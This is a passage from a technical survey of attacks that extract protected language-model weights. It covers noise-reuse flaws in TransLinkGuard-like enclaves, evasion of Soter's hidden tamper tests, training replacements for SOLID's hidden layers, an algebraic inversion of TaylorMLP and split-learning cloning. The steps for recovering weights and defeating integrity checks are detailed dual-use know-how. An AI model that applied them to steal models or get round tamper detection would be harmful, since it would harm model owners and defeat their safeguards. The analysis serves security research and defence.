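Doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Recovering all 126 layers of the largest model would take about nine days on the single processor thread the researchers used, and less if the attacker ran the calculation in parallel.

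These times come from the simulation and leave out the wait for a real enclave. On the SGX machine, a 128-token prompt took 3.61 seconds with stored noise, so 113 prompts would take about seven minutes. The attacker could collect the data for all 32 layers from the same prompts by overwriting the activation at every layer as each prompt passes through.

An attacker who already knows the noise subspace could also use far fewer calls by testing many positions at once. Suppose an input has 144 different nonzero numbers and zeros everywhere else. About 99% of the entries in the answer are then pure noise. The attacker picks ten entries, assumes they are pure noise, solves for the ten coefficients and subtracts the noise from the whole answer. This assumption is right about 90% of the time, in which case exactly 144 nonzero numbers remain. Because they are all different, the attacker can match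 each one to its input position. This would recover the whole shuffle in about 110 calls. Saini and colleagues did not try this attack, but it shows that a limit of several thousand calls would offer little protection.

### Attempts to hide the noise better

The attack works even if the attacker does not know K. In the simulation, each of the first ten answers to a zero vector added one new dimension, and further answers added none. The attack always succeeded with K answers and failed completely with fewer.

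Saini and colleagues also tried building each m from a random selection of the stored vectors. This only delayed the attacker, who needed more answers before every stored vector had appeared. A larger K did not lower the attack's success rate either, though the time the attack needed grew in proportion to K.

They suggest that an enclave could watch for suspicious inputs, such as repeated zero vectors, and slow down or end the session, although this would not fix the underlying flaw and might not catch a patient attacker. If someone records d + K ordinary activations and the enclave's masked answers, at least K independent linear combinations of the activations equal zero. The same combinations of the answers give pure noise, just as zero vectors would. The attacker can then filter the noise out of all the answers and solve linear equations for the shuffle. Known-input access is therefore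 enough in principle, again with 14,346 pairs, provided the recorded activations vary in every direction.

### Does TransLinkGuard reuse its noise?

Li and colleagues describe m as a one-time pad, meaning noise that the enclave uses only once, and their published design does not call for stored noise. They say that the model's provider or the enclave can compute mW offline, before a request arrives, and they cite Slalom, which never reuses a mask. Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom enclave regenerated its masks from a short seed and kept the precomputed effects, encrypted, outside its own memory. The attack therefore breaks what Saini and colleagues call a "TLG-like" implementation, which they consider likely, rather than TransLinkGuard as published.

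Whether developers would take the shortcut depends on how many single-use masks a device can prepare. For each token, LLaMA-3 8B needs 4,096 32-bit numbers at each of 32 layers, or 512 KB. Masks for 1,000 tokens would fill about half a gigabyte of ordinary storage, and the enclave would need 37 minutes to compute their effects at 70 ms per layer. A phone that answers a few questions a day could do this while charging, but a busy machine would soon run out of masks. Saini and colleagues mention that a trusted server could supply the masks instead, though the device would then need a network connection.

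The TransLinkGuard paper avoids this problem by leaving preparation out of its reported overhead. It reports that the enclave adds less than 0.1% to the model's computation, but this figure counts only operations done after a request arrives and is not based on timings on a device. An enclave that prepared its own masks would have to multiply by every layer's W once per token, and in LLaMA-3 8B these matrices hold nearly a quarter of the model's weights. Saini and colleagues are therefore right that there is pressure to reuse noise, but they compare stored noise only with the slowest alternative, in which the enclave computes the noise's effect during the request.

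The TransLinkGuard team does not appear to have replied publicly to the attack. *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a later design by the same lead author, but it was published before the attack.

Fresh noise would prevent this attack but would not protect W on its own. Unlike a defense that leaves noise in the outputs, the enclave removes its noise exactly, so anyone watching the whole exchange sees a and h go in and the shuffled version of h + aW come out. An attacker can set a to zero and give every entry of h a different value, which reveals the next layer's order in one call. The attacker can then recover W the same way chosen inputs recover any linear layer, by setting h to zero and sending the unit vectors as a. This gives one row of W per call, in 14,336 calls.

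Li and colleagues considered an attacker who imitates the whole exchange, but they tested only training a replacement, which they judged impractical because W has so many weights. Solving equations avoids that difficulty. The calculation applies to the Llama version, where normalization comes at the start of the next layer. The original design normalizes the sum inside the enclave, which would make the equations harder to solve. Neither paper tested solving the equations.

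### The hidden test inputs in Soter and TSQP

The second attack by Saini and colleagues defeats the known-answer tests that Soter and TSQP use to detect tampering.

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) specifies that the enclave reuses random inputs to test the GPU for tampering. The enclave stores ten of these inputs for each layer on the GPU, along with the correct outputs. To make each new test, it adds up a random selection of the inputs with random coefficients, then combines the stored outputs in the same way to get the expected answer. It sends a test with every transfer to the GPU. Shen and colleagues report a 99.9% chance of detecting tampering within ten tests, and argue that attackers cannot spot the tests because the tests have the same statistical distribution as normal inputs.

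A single test may look normal, but all the tests for a layer lie in the same ten-dimensional subspace. To find it, the attacker records two separate batches of traffic, each from at least ten unrelated requests. The vectors in each batch span the test subspace and many other directions that come from unrelated activations. The two spans should therefore have only the test subspace in common, and the attacker can find it by solving linear equations. The attacker can then process any vector in the subspace correctly and alter the rest.

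This attack requires no chosen inputs. In the simulation, it perfectly separated tests from real activations once each batch covered ten requests. But the simulated activations came from a normal distribution. Real activations vary less freely, so two large batches could also overlap in other directions. Saini and colleagues say TSQP uses the same method as Soter, but they simulated only Soter's.

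Defeating the check can also put the weights at risk, because the attacker can then shift activations, as in the attacks on secure inference protocols.

Slalom's check is safer, even though it also reuses a secret. The enclave chooses a secret random vector s and computes Ws once. When the GPU returns y as the product xW, the enclave tests whether y·s equals x·(Ws). For the matrix W in LLaMA-3 8B, this takes 18,432 multiplications instead of 58.7 million. The enclave never sends s or any vector made from it, so the attacker has nothing to collect and filter. According to Tramèr and Boneh, using the same s for n checks makes a missed error at most n times as likely.

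## Training replacements for hidden language model layers

Equation solving has not yet worked on attention, so it cannot recover a complete transformer layer from its inputs and outputs. An attacker can instead replace the hidden layer with an untrained one of the same shape and train it until the model works again. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tried this on five language models. The copies worked fairly well when the hidden layer was the last one and did not work at all when it was the first. The researchers treated the chosen layers as hidden but ran everything on ordinary GPUs, not secure hardware.

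The paper proposes a design called SOLID for customers, such as hospitals, that want to run and adapt a vendor's model on their own machines. The vendor keeps the first one or two decoder layers (each an attention step followed by a feed-forward block) in secure hardware and gives the customer the rest to fine-tune. Hiding these layers makes fine-tuning only slightly less effective. Fine-tuning for math raised Llama2-70B's score on the GSM8K benchmark from 53.2% to 62.4% with two layers hidden, and to 64.1% with none hidden.

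### Three ways to train the copy

The attacker knows the architecture of every layer and the weights of the open ones. They can also send any text and record both the hidden block's output and the model's final answer. The table that turns tokens into vectors is open too, so the attacker knows the first layer's input (known-input access).

Let H be the hidden block, x its input, and H_φ the replacement, with trainable weights φ. Let w be the weights of the open layers and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the model's answer. Huang and colleagues tested three ways to train H_φ.

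SEM trains the replacement on the hidden block's own outputs and leaves the rest of the model out. It minimizes the average squared error

L(φ) = mean of ‖H_φ(x) − H(x)‖².

FT-closed puts the replacement into the model and trains it on the original's answers. The open layers stay fixed, and only φ changes, to minimize

L(φ) = −Σ log p(y_t | prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1}; φ, w).

FT-all uses this second loss but trains φ and w together, so the open layers can adjust to flaws in the replacement block. The resulting model may work even if that block behaves quite differently from the hidden one.

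SEM gets far more information per token: 4,096 numbers in Llama2-7B, instead of a single answer token.

### Measuring the copies

The five models were Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, the smallest of which has 1.3 billion parameters. The main attack used 51,000 examples, half of them instructions from the Alpaca dataset and half exam questions from the MMLU benchmark's auxiliary training set. Four larger datasets had 100,000 to 500,000 examples.

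Huang and colleagues tested the copies on sixteen benchmarks covering reasoning, reading, factual knowledge, code, math and general ability. For each benchmark they calculated the distillation ratio, the copy's score divided by the original's. A copy that scores 40% where the original scores 50% has a ratio of 80%. The ratio compares accuracy on the tasks and doesn't measure how often the two models give the same answer.

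These are the average ratios when the attacker trained all layers:

| Hidden part | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last decoder layer | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| First one or two layers (SOLID) | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| All but the first six layers | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Whole model | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

The first row shows DarkneTZ's approach applied to language models, with only the last layer hidden. The third row comes from SAP-DP, a design that also adds noise to the model's outputs. The other two training methods gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B, with 77% to 78% when the last layer was hidden and 22% to 23% when the first two were hidden.

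A ratio of 22% might suggest that the copy kept a fifth of the original's ability, but it had kept none. The raw scores for Llama2-70B make this clear:

| Benchmark | Original | Last two layers hidden | First two layers hidden | Whole model hidden | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 80.7% | 79.1% | 50.5% | 50.8% | 50% |
| MMLU (four options) | 63.1% | 63.6% | 23.2% | 23.0% | 25% |
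| TriviaQA (facts) | 73.5% | 52.7% | 0% | 0% | about 0% |
| GSM8K (math) | 53.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 0% | about 0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 25.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | about 0% |

Guessing at random on the eight benchmarks with fixed options and getting everything else wrong would give an average ratio of about 23%. Matching the security of a fully hidden model therefore means that both attacks failed completely. This is expected when the whole model is hidden, since nobody could train a 70-billion-parameter language model from scratch on 51,000 examples, but it is much more surprising when only two of the 80 layers are hidden.

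More data did not help against SOLID. On Llama2-7B, increasing the training data from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the ratio from 25.3% to 25.8% when the first layer was hidden, and from 86.5% to 96.9% when the last layer was hidden.

Some of that second increase may come from learning new material rather than copying the hidden layer more accurately. The largest dataset included 20,000 math problems and 180,000 answers written by other language models. Even in the main attack, the copy of Llama2-7B with its last layer replaced scored 110% of the original's result on MMLU, probably because half of its training data was similar questions.

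### Which layers are hardest to replace

Huang and colleagues also hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, from layer 0 at the bottom to layer 31 at the top. In this experiment, the ratio is the copy's average score divided by the original's, and it is 31% when the whole model is hidden.

| Hidden layer | 0 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation ratio | 31% | 32% | 37% | 44% | 51% | 63% | 75% | 86% |

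The paper describes layer 14 as a transition. The attack fails up to that layer, and after it the ratio climbs steadily. Different abilities return at different points. With layer 16 hidden, the copy scored 43% on MMLU, close to the original's 46%, but solved no math problems. It solved 8% of them with layer 26 hidden and 16% with layer 30 hidden, compared with 20% for the original.

The depth of the transition varies by model. In Mistral-7B, the ratio began to rise clearly at about layer 24. In Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, where the researchers hid two layers at a time, only the first pair resisted the attack. When they hid the third and fourth layers instead, the ratio was 56% in both models. A vendor that hid an early layer without testing it could therefore get much less protection than expected.

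The ratio also depends on how much of the first layer the vendor hides. Hiding only the attention key matrix in Llama2-7B gave a ratio of 85%. Since that matrix holds about 0.25% of the model's weights, much of the remaining loss probably came from retraining the open layers on a narrow dataset. Some of the loss in the last-layer attack may have the same cause.

The ratio was still 55% with about 160 million of the first layer's 200 million weights hidden, and fell to 29% only when the whole layer was hidden. The attacker then had a quarter more weights to learn, but no correct weights in that layer to start from. This suggests that the attack failed because of where training started, and that the observations may have held enough information for it to succeed.

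### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support their advice to hide early layers with a theorem about a simplified transformer. Its input X has one row per token, and each layer computes

φ(X) = X + S(X)X, with S(X) = softmax(XQ(XK)ᵀ / (√d_Q ‖X‖²)).

Q and K are the query and key matrices, d_Q is their width, and the softmax makes each row of S add up to 1. Each layer therefore adds a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors to each token's vector. This model has no feed-forward blocks, no value or output matrices in the attention step, and no separate normalization layers.

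The theorem considers what happens as the number of layers L goes to infinity. The attacker replaces the layer at depth αL, where α is between 0 and 1, and keeps every other layer exactly as it was. The replacement's weights come from a continuous random distribution. For some threshold α* between 0 and 1, the theorem has two parts:

1. If α is below α*, the copy's output, scaled to a fixed size, almost surely has rank one. Every token ends up with the same vector, so the output no longer distinguishes between them.
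2. If α is above α*, there is at least one original model and one input for which this collapse does not happen, whatever weights the replacement has.

The second part rules out only one kind of failure in one constructed case, so it does not show that later layers are easy to copy.

The proof splits the tokens' vectors into their common average and their differences from it. One lemma states that the average doubles at every layer. Another states that the differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1, so they eventually become negligible relative to the average. If β were 0.5, for example, the differences would shrink relative to the average by at least 25% per layer, or by a factor of about ten billion over 80 layers.

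But the same two lemmas apply to the original model, before any layer is replaced, so it would collapse too unless the average were exactly zero. A working language model does not give every token the same vector, so the simplified model leaves out whatever prevents this. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a copy to fail where the original succeeds.

The first lemma is also wrong as stated, because it needs the columns of S to sum to 1 and softmax guarantees this only for the rows. For example, if two tokens have one feature each, with values 1 and 0, and Q times K equals ln 9, then the rows of S are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the layer returns 1.9 and 0.5. The total rises from 1 to 2.4, but the lemma requires 2. A corrected proof could probably still show that the tokens become alike, but it would also show this for the original.

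Even if the theorem were sound, it would not measure how hard the hidden layer is to recover. The phrase "drawn from a continuous distribution" covers both random weights and the true weights with an error of one part in a billion. The theorem's conclusion would apply equally to an attacker who guessed the layer and to one who found it by regression, by choosing inputs or by starting from good weights, even though the size of the error matters in a real model with 32 or 80 layers.

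### A score based on random weights

The support for SOLID therefore comes from experiments. Training a copy for every possible choice of hidden layers would take a lot of compute, so SOLID uses a score called distillation difficulty to choose which layers to hide. The score is the model's average loss on 1,500 test examples after random weights replace the hidden layers and before any training. SOLID hides layers from the bottom up until the score is within 5% of the score for a fully hidden model.

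Huang and colleagues justify this by arguing that training moves a very large network's weights only slightly, so the loss at the start predicts the loss at the end. In Llama2-7B, the score was 11.1 with only the first layer randomized, 11.2 with every layer randomized and 3.1 with only layer 30 randomized. Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 32,000 tokens would give 10.4. Randomizing the first layer alone therefore makes the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing, and training has to start from there.

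In four of the models, the score predicted the attack's results well. Its correlation with the distillation ratio was between −0.92 and −0.98, so higher scores went with worse copies. In OPT-350M, a smaller model with 24 layers, the correlation was only −0.33. The middle layers of that model were the hardest to replace, so SOLID could not find the best layers to hide by starting from the bottom.

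More generally, the score is limited because it assumes an attacker who starts with random weights. A vendor can use it to compare choices of which layers to hide from that attacker, but not to assess the risk from someone who has a better starting point or does not train a replacement at all.

### Stronger regression and chosen inputs

If the attacker's 51,000 texts averaged only 100 tokens each, they would give 5.1 million boundary pairs, or about 21 billion output numbers. A layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million weights, so there would be roughly 100 equations for each unknown. Many of those equations would be partly redundant, since ordinary text covers only some of the possible inputs, but a lack of data still doesn't easily explain why SEM failed on a single layer.

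The two methods that train on answers used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is typical for fine-tuning a model that already works. With 51,000 examples, a batch size of 128 and five passes through the data, they made only about 2,000 updates. These settings make them a weak test of whether anyone can train a new layer from scratch. SEM was a stronger test. Its learning rate was more than seven times as high, and it made 30 passes, or about 48,000 updates, but it still ended near random guessing.

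The reported results are benchmark scores, which do not show how closely the SEM copy matched the hidden block. The copy's outputs might have been far off, or nearly right with small errors that the later layers magnified. An attacker would try a better optimizer in the first case and a round of fine-tuning in the second.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) describes a more informative way to test a replacement. It fits simple functions to the change one layer makes to each token, puts the fitted function in the layer's place, and measures how much the model's output probabilities shift. The functions include low-rank linear maps, rotations and small neural networks. They treat each token separately, so they cannot reproduce attention, but an attacker could use one as a first approximation and train the rest. The paper is a study of model behavior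 and does not include an attack.

Huang and colleagues trained only on ordinary text, so their results do not cover chosen inputs either. SOLID's placement is a weakness against such inputs, because the first layer's input comes straight from the token table instead of through other layers, and the machine's owner may be able to overwrite it.

One simple choice would remove most of the difficulty of attention. In models like Llama, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1, whatever the query and key matrices contain. For a one-token input x, the hidden layer therefore computes

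h = x + W_o W_v x̂ and y = h + F(ĥ),

where the hats mark normalized vectors, W_v and W_o are the attention step's value and output matrices, and F is the feed-forward block. What remains is one linear step and a gated block like those that Shi and Fu recovered in isolation. The normalization in front of F would still prevent their method from working unchanged. The attacker would also need longer inputs to work out the query and key matrices. Huang and colleagues did not try anything of this kind, and their results neither confirm nor rule out that it would work.

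### Better starting weights

An attacker may be able to start from a public model's weights instead of random ones. Many proprietary models are fine-tuned versions of public models, and fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If the vendor started from a public Llama model, an attacker could replace the hidden layer with the public version of that layer. The resulting model would probably work reasonably well before any training. SOLID's experiments did not test this case, since each replacement started from random weights.

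Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues on disguised weights, shows how useful a public model can be as a starting point. The attacker collects several differently disguised versions of the same matrix and uses the public model to put their columns in a common order. Comparing the versions then exposes the low-rank masks and the entries that sparse masks have altered. This produces an approximate model, and fine-tuning it on less than 1% of the original amount of training data removes most of the remaining errors.

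Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and got accurate copies from several published designs. They also proposed two new disguises that mix rows and columns more thoroughly. These reduced the copies' accuracy, on average, to what an attacker would get without seeing any weights, but the researchers did not adapt Collapse to them.

Collapse would not work against SOLID as it stands, because SOLID does not release the hidden layers in any form. The other 2026 attacks on protected language models, by Liu and colleagues and by Saini and colleagues, would not work either, because both start from disguised weights on the GPU. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete parameter recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters. Saini and colleagues' exact copy of LLaMA-3 8B is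 a counterexample, but they produced it only in simulation, and it was possible only because the GPU already held every weight in shuffled order.

*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) includes a tool for training replacements. Most of its 64 modules are attacks on language models and the systems around them. The "body-extraction" module queries the layers that a server keeps private and trains a student network to imitate them. In testing, the student matched the hidden layers on new queries better than an untrained network did. But the hidden layers were a small artificial network generated by the software, so the test shows that the code runs but provides little evidence about real language models. No published result therefore shows any of these attacks breaking SOLID's placement of hidden layers, but that placement has faced only fairly simple attacks.

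### TaylorMLP and the limits of a failed attack

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second defense, TaylorMLP, which shows how misleading a failed training attack can be. TaylorMLP hides part of each feed-forward block without secure hardware. The developer withholds some weights and releases numbers computed from them. Customers can use these numbers to run the model, but several times more slowly than the original, and they have to ask for the real weights if they want full speed.

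The block computes W·Act(z + b) + c, where z is the result of an open first matrix, Act is the activation function, and W, b and c are secret. TaylorMLP replaces Act with a Taylor series, a sum of powers of the distance between z and a fixed reference point z₀. The developer releases z₀ and the coefficients of the series, each of which combines a secret weight with a derivative of Act:

Θ₀ = W·Act(z₀ + b) + c, Θ₁ = W·Act′(z₀ + b), Θ₂ = W·Act″(z₀ + b)/2, and so on.

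With terms up to the eighth power, Llama-3-8B kept its accuracy but took about ten times as long per token. With terms only up to the fourth power, it was almost as accurate and took about four times as long.

To test the defense, Wang and colleagues replaced the secret weights in Llama-3-8B with random ones and trained the new weights to match the original's output probabilities. The original had a perplexity of 12.72 on a set of Wikipedia articles. The copy's perplexity is 256.62 in the paper's table and 265.62 in its text, probably because someone swapped two digits. Either way, the copy was useless, and in one example it kept repeating a meaningless word.

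The attack was also very weak. The attacker had to train 1.31 billion weights spread over all 32 layers, with only one pass through 35,600 web texts. At 64 texts per batch, that is about 556 updates, and the learning rate was half what Huang and colleagues used for fine-tuning. SOLID's results are better evidence because the attacker there had to replace only one or two layers and trained for longer.

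In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Phi-2 on question-answering tasks after randomizing the secret weights. Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 46% to 8%. On one four-option multiple-choice test it scored 2%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form.

Training is also the wrong way to attack this design. Wang and colleagues state that nobody can feasibly work out the original weights from the released numbers, but their own formulas allow it. Take one entry of W and let t = z₀ + b for the matching hidden unit. Dividing the second coefficient by the first cancels W:

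Θ₂/Θ₁ = Act″(t) / (2·Act′(t)).

The activation function is public, so t is the only unknown in the ratio. The attacker finds the t that gives the observed ratio and then computes W = Θ₁/Act′(t). If more than one t fits, the attacker uses the later coefficients to identify the right one.

For example, suppose the activation function is SiLU, the secret weight is 3 and t is 0. Act′(0) and Act″(0) both equal 0.5, so the developer releases Θ₁ = 1.5 and Θ₂ = 0.75. The ratio Θ₂/Θ₁ is 0.5, which matches t = 0, and the weight is 1.5/0.5 = 3. The bias is t − z₀, and c follows from Θ₀. The recovery needs no queries or training data, and the only errors come from rounding in the released numbers. In Llama-3-8B the feed-forward blocks have no biases, so t equals the public z₀, and a single division recovers each hidden weight.

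## Rebuilding one half of a model in split learning

The attacker in the SOLID experiments knew what went into the hidden layers. In split learning, a client and a server each train part of a network. The server sees only the output of the client's layers, while the client receives only training signals from the server's layers. Attackers in both positions have rebuilt the layers hidden from them. None of the experiments in this section used secure hardware, but the server's position is similar to that of someone whose machine has an enclave holding a network's first layers.

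### What crosses the split

Split learning divides a network between client and server, as split inference does, but also trains both parts. Let x be the client's private input and f₁ the function that its layers compute. Each training step has four stages:

1. The client computes the activation h = f₁(x) and sends it to the server, usually with the correct label.
2. The server computes a prediction and the loss L, which measures how wrong the prediction is.
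3. The server updates its own layers and sends back the gradient ∂L/∂h, which shows how a small change in each entry of h would change the loss.
4. The client uses this gradient to update its layers.

A client that wants to keep its labels private can also hold the last layers and compute the loss itself. If there are several clients, they take turns training, and each passes the first layers' weights to the next. In split federated learning, they instead train in parallel and regularly average their copies of these weights.

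| Attacker | Hidden part | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Client's first layers | Their outputs, but not their inputs |
| Client | Server's last layers | Gradients for activations and labels it chooses |
| User who intercepts traffic | Both parts | Its own inputs, the activations and often the answers |

### Guessing the input and the weights together

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) describes an attack by a server with output-only access to the client's layers. The server follows the protocol and knows the architecture of those layers, but it has no weights, no similar data and no way to choose the client's inputs.

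The server creates a random copy of the client's layers, f̃₁, with weights θ̃, and a guessed image x̃. It then alternates between two problems:

- Keep θ̃ fixed and change x̃ to minimize MSE(f̃₁(θ̃, x̃), h) + λ·TV(x̃).
- Keep x̃ fixed and change θ̃ to minimize MSE(f̃₁(θ̃, x̃), h).

MSE is the mean squared error between the copy's output and the activation the client sent. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so minimizing it favors smooth images, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers found that updating the image and the weights at the same time often worked poorly. Alternating between the two took one to five minutes per image on a personal computer.

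Rebuilding the client's layer is difficult because many pairs of guessed weights and inputs produce the same output. Suppose the layer multiplies one number by a secret weight, and the server receives 12. The true weight and input might be 3 and 4, but 2 and 6 fit equally well. If the next input is 5, the real layer returns 15, while a copy with a weight of 2 returns 10. A copy can therefore reproduce every output the server has received and still fail on real data. More outputs from the same layer would not help, because a weight of 2 would fit them all if each guessed input were 1.5 times the true one. With many inputs and outputs, the same ambiguity extends to any invertible change of coordinates, as in the output-only attack on language models' last layers.

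The structure of images and convolutions rules out most of these alternatives. Pixel values have a known range, neighboring pixels tend to be similar, and a convolution applies the same few weights across the whole image. For example, a layer with sixteen 3-by-3 filters has 160 weights and biases. Applied to a 28-by-28 grayscale image without padding, it produces 10,816 numbers, far more than the 944 unknown weights, biases and pixels. The problem gets harder with depth because further layers add weights, while pooling and dense layers usually shrink the output. The smoothness penalty does not determine the scale, since a lower-contrast image has a smaller penalty and larger weights can compensate for the lower contrast.

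Erdoğan and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). The table gives the clone's accuracy on test images, by the number of layers the client holds:

| Client's layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 88% | 71% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 84.3% | 54.0% |
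| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 11.5% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

Random guessing would score 10% on each dataset. The clone is nearly as accurate as the original when the client holds one to three layers and the images are simple. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 13 percentage points lower even when the client holds one layer.

These figures measure the clone's accuracy, not how often it agrees with the original or how closely the weights match. The researchers did not claim functional equivalence. The tests also used few images, with results averaged over five sets of ten.

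Recovering the client's private images more accurately did not always give the server a better clone of the client's layers. On Fashion-MNIST, when the number of hidden layers rose from two to four, the mean squared error of the recovered images fell from 0.197 to 0.119, but the clone's accuracy also fell, from 84% to 66%.

### When the client keeps only the last layer

Erdoğan and colleagues also considered a client that holds only the labels and the last layer. The server has that layer's input, because its own layers produced it, and receives the gradient for each training example. To find the label, it creates a copy of the last layer with random weights, computes the gradient that each possible label would give, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one it received. This method identified every label correctly.

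The reason is easiest to see in the gradient for the layer's biases. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct class, so the only negative entry marks the label. For example, if the probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the second class is correct, the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3).

The server can then train its own last layer on the recovered labels. Erdoğan and colleagues argue that this layer would work as well as the client's, since both would learn from the same data in the same way. The attack does not recover the client's weights, but someone who wants a working model may not need them.

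### Why distance correlation does not protect the weights

A common defense in split learning comes from Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*. The client adds a penalty to its training loss:

α₁·DCOR(X, Z) + α₂·(classification loss),

where X is the raw data and Z the activations that leave the client. DCOR, or distance correlation, measures how strongly two sets of values depend on each other, including in non-linear ways. A larger α₁ pushes the client's layers to remove more information about the input, usually at some cost in accuracy.

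Erdoğan and colleagues ran UnSplit against clients with three layers trained this way:

| Dataset | α₁ | Client's accuracy | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 1 | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 82.3% | 82.7% |

The clones were as accurate as the originals. They also did better than the clones of undefended three-layer clients, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because the client trained for only 10 epochs here instead of 20. The researchers did not test CIFAR-10, where the penalty made training too slow.

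This penalty changes which weights the client learns, but the server still receives exact outputs computed with them, so there is no reason to expect it to hide the weights. A layer that keeps less information about its input may even be easier to imitate. Vepakomma and colleagues designed the penalty to stop people from reconstructing raw data, and they list model extraction among the attacks they do not consider.

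### Recovering inputs by taking over the client's training

The penalty also fails to protect inputs against a server that breaks the protocol. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes an attack called feature-space hijacking, in which the server ignores the agreed task and uses the gradients it returns to train the client's layers for its own purposes.

To recover the client's images, the server trains three networks. A pilot network turns public images into activations, and a decoder turns those activations back into images. A discriminator learns to distinguish the pilot's activations from the client's. The server then sends the client gradients that push the client's activations to look like the pilot's. Once they do, the decoder can turn the client's activations back into images too. This took about 1,000 rounds for handwritten digits and 3,000 for faces.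 The server needed public images similar to the client's, but it did not need to know the client's architecture.

On MNIST, distance correlation stopped the attack only when α₁ was so large that the client could no longer learn anything useful. Even then, the server could make the attack work by multiplying its own loss by 25.

Feature-space hijacking recovers inputs without recovering the function that the client computes. The discriminator compares distributions of activations, because the server cannot match each activation to the input that produced it. If inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, for example, the functions f(x) = x and f̃(x) = −x have the same output distribution, so no discriminator can tell them apart, even though they differ everywhere except at zero. In the experiments, the decoded images closely resembled the originals, so the pilot and the client must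 have represented images similarly, but the method does not force their weights to match.

The attack also destroys the value of the client's layers to a model thief, because by the end the server's gradients have trained them to imitate the pilot instead of performing the task the client agreed to.

### Training a stand-in for the client

Later attacks train a substitute for the client's layers, mostly to help reconstruct the client's data. *LightSplit* (2026) describes three of them, PCAT, FORA and SDAR. FORA trains the substitute on public data to produce features similar to the client's, while SDAR uses auxiliary data and the server's layers, which retain information from training with the real client.

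PCAT is the attack most relevant to model theft. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the server puts a "pseudo-client" in front of its layers and trains it on a small labeled dataset to perform the original task. This happens during the real training, so that the pseudo-client follows the real client's progress. The server's layers are trained on the real client's activations, so a pseudo-client that makes them classify correctly must produce activations they can use. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) calls this functionality stealing and notes that the server does not need to know the structure of the client's network.

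This is the same idea as replacing a hidden language model layer and training the replacement while the open layers stay fixed. Unlike UnSplit, it doesn't have to guess the inputs, because the server uses data it already has, though that data must be suitable and labeled. Like UnSplit, it can be expected to produce a working substitute rather than the original weights.

### What gradients reveal about the server's layers

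A client faces the opposite problem, because it knows its own layers and wants the server's. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) studies a malicious client that knows the server's architecture and loss function but not its weights. The paper assumes that the server returns gradients but withholds predictions, because older extraction attacks work very well when predictions are available. One of these attacks accurately copied the last five layers with two million queries, using only random noise as data.

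A gradient can contain much more information than a prediction. For a linear function with one output, f(h) = w·h, the gradient with respect to h is w, so a single call reveals every weight. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, gradients reveal each neuron's combined incoming and outgoing weights, apart from their sign. Li and colleagues say that finding the signs requires predictions, so they train replacement models instead.

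But gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss also reveal the predictions if the client can send the same activation with different labels. Let p_j be the probability the server gives to class j, and let J_j be the vector that shows how that class's logit changes with each entry of h. If the client sends label c, the returned gradient is

g_c = Σ_j p_j J_j − J_c.

Subtracting the gradients for two labels gives g_c − g_k = J_k − J_c, so the probabilities drop out. The gradients also satisfy

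Σ_c p_c g_c = 0.

The client can therefore find the probabilities by looking for positive weights that add up to 1 and make the gradients cancel.

For example, suppose a two-class server has J₁ = (2, 1), J₂ = (0, 3) and class probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The server returns the gradient (−0.5, 0.5) for label 1 and (1.5, −1.5) for label 2. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (−2, 2), which is J₂ − J₁. The weighted gradients sum to zero when the first has three times the weight of the second, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

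If the server holds a single linear layer, J_j is the row of weights for class j. One call per class, however wide the activation is, then gives all the differences between rows, and the probabilities give the differences between biases. The calculation works only if the server's layers stay the same between calls, and with more than two classes the gradients must also vary in enough independent directions. Li and colleagues did not use this calculation, so their results probably understate what a client could learn from a server whose weights are frozen.

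### Five attacks on the server's layers

Li and colleagues tested five ways to train a replacement:

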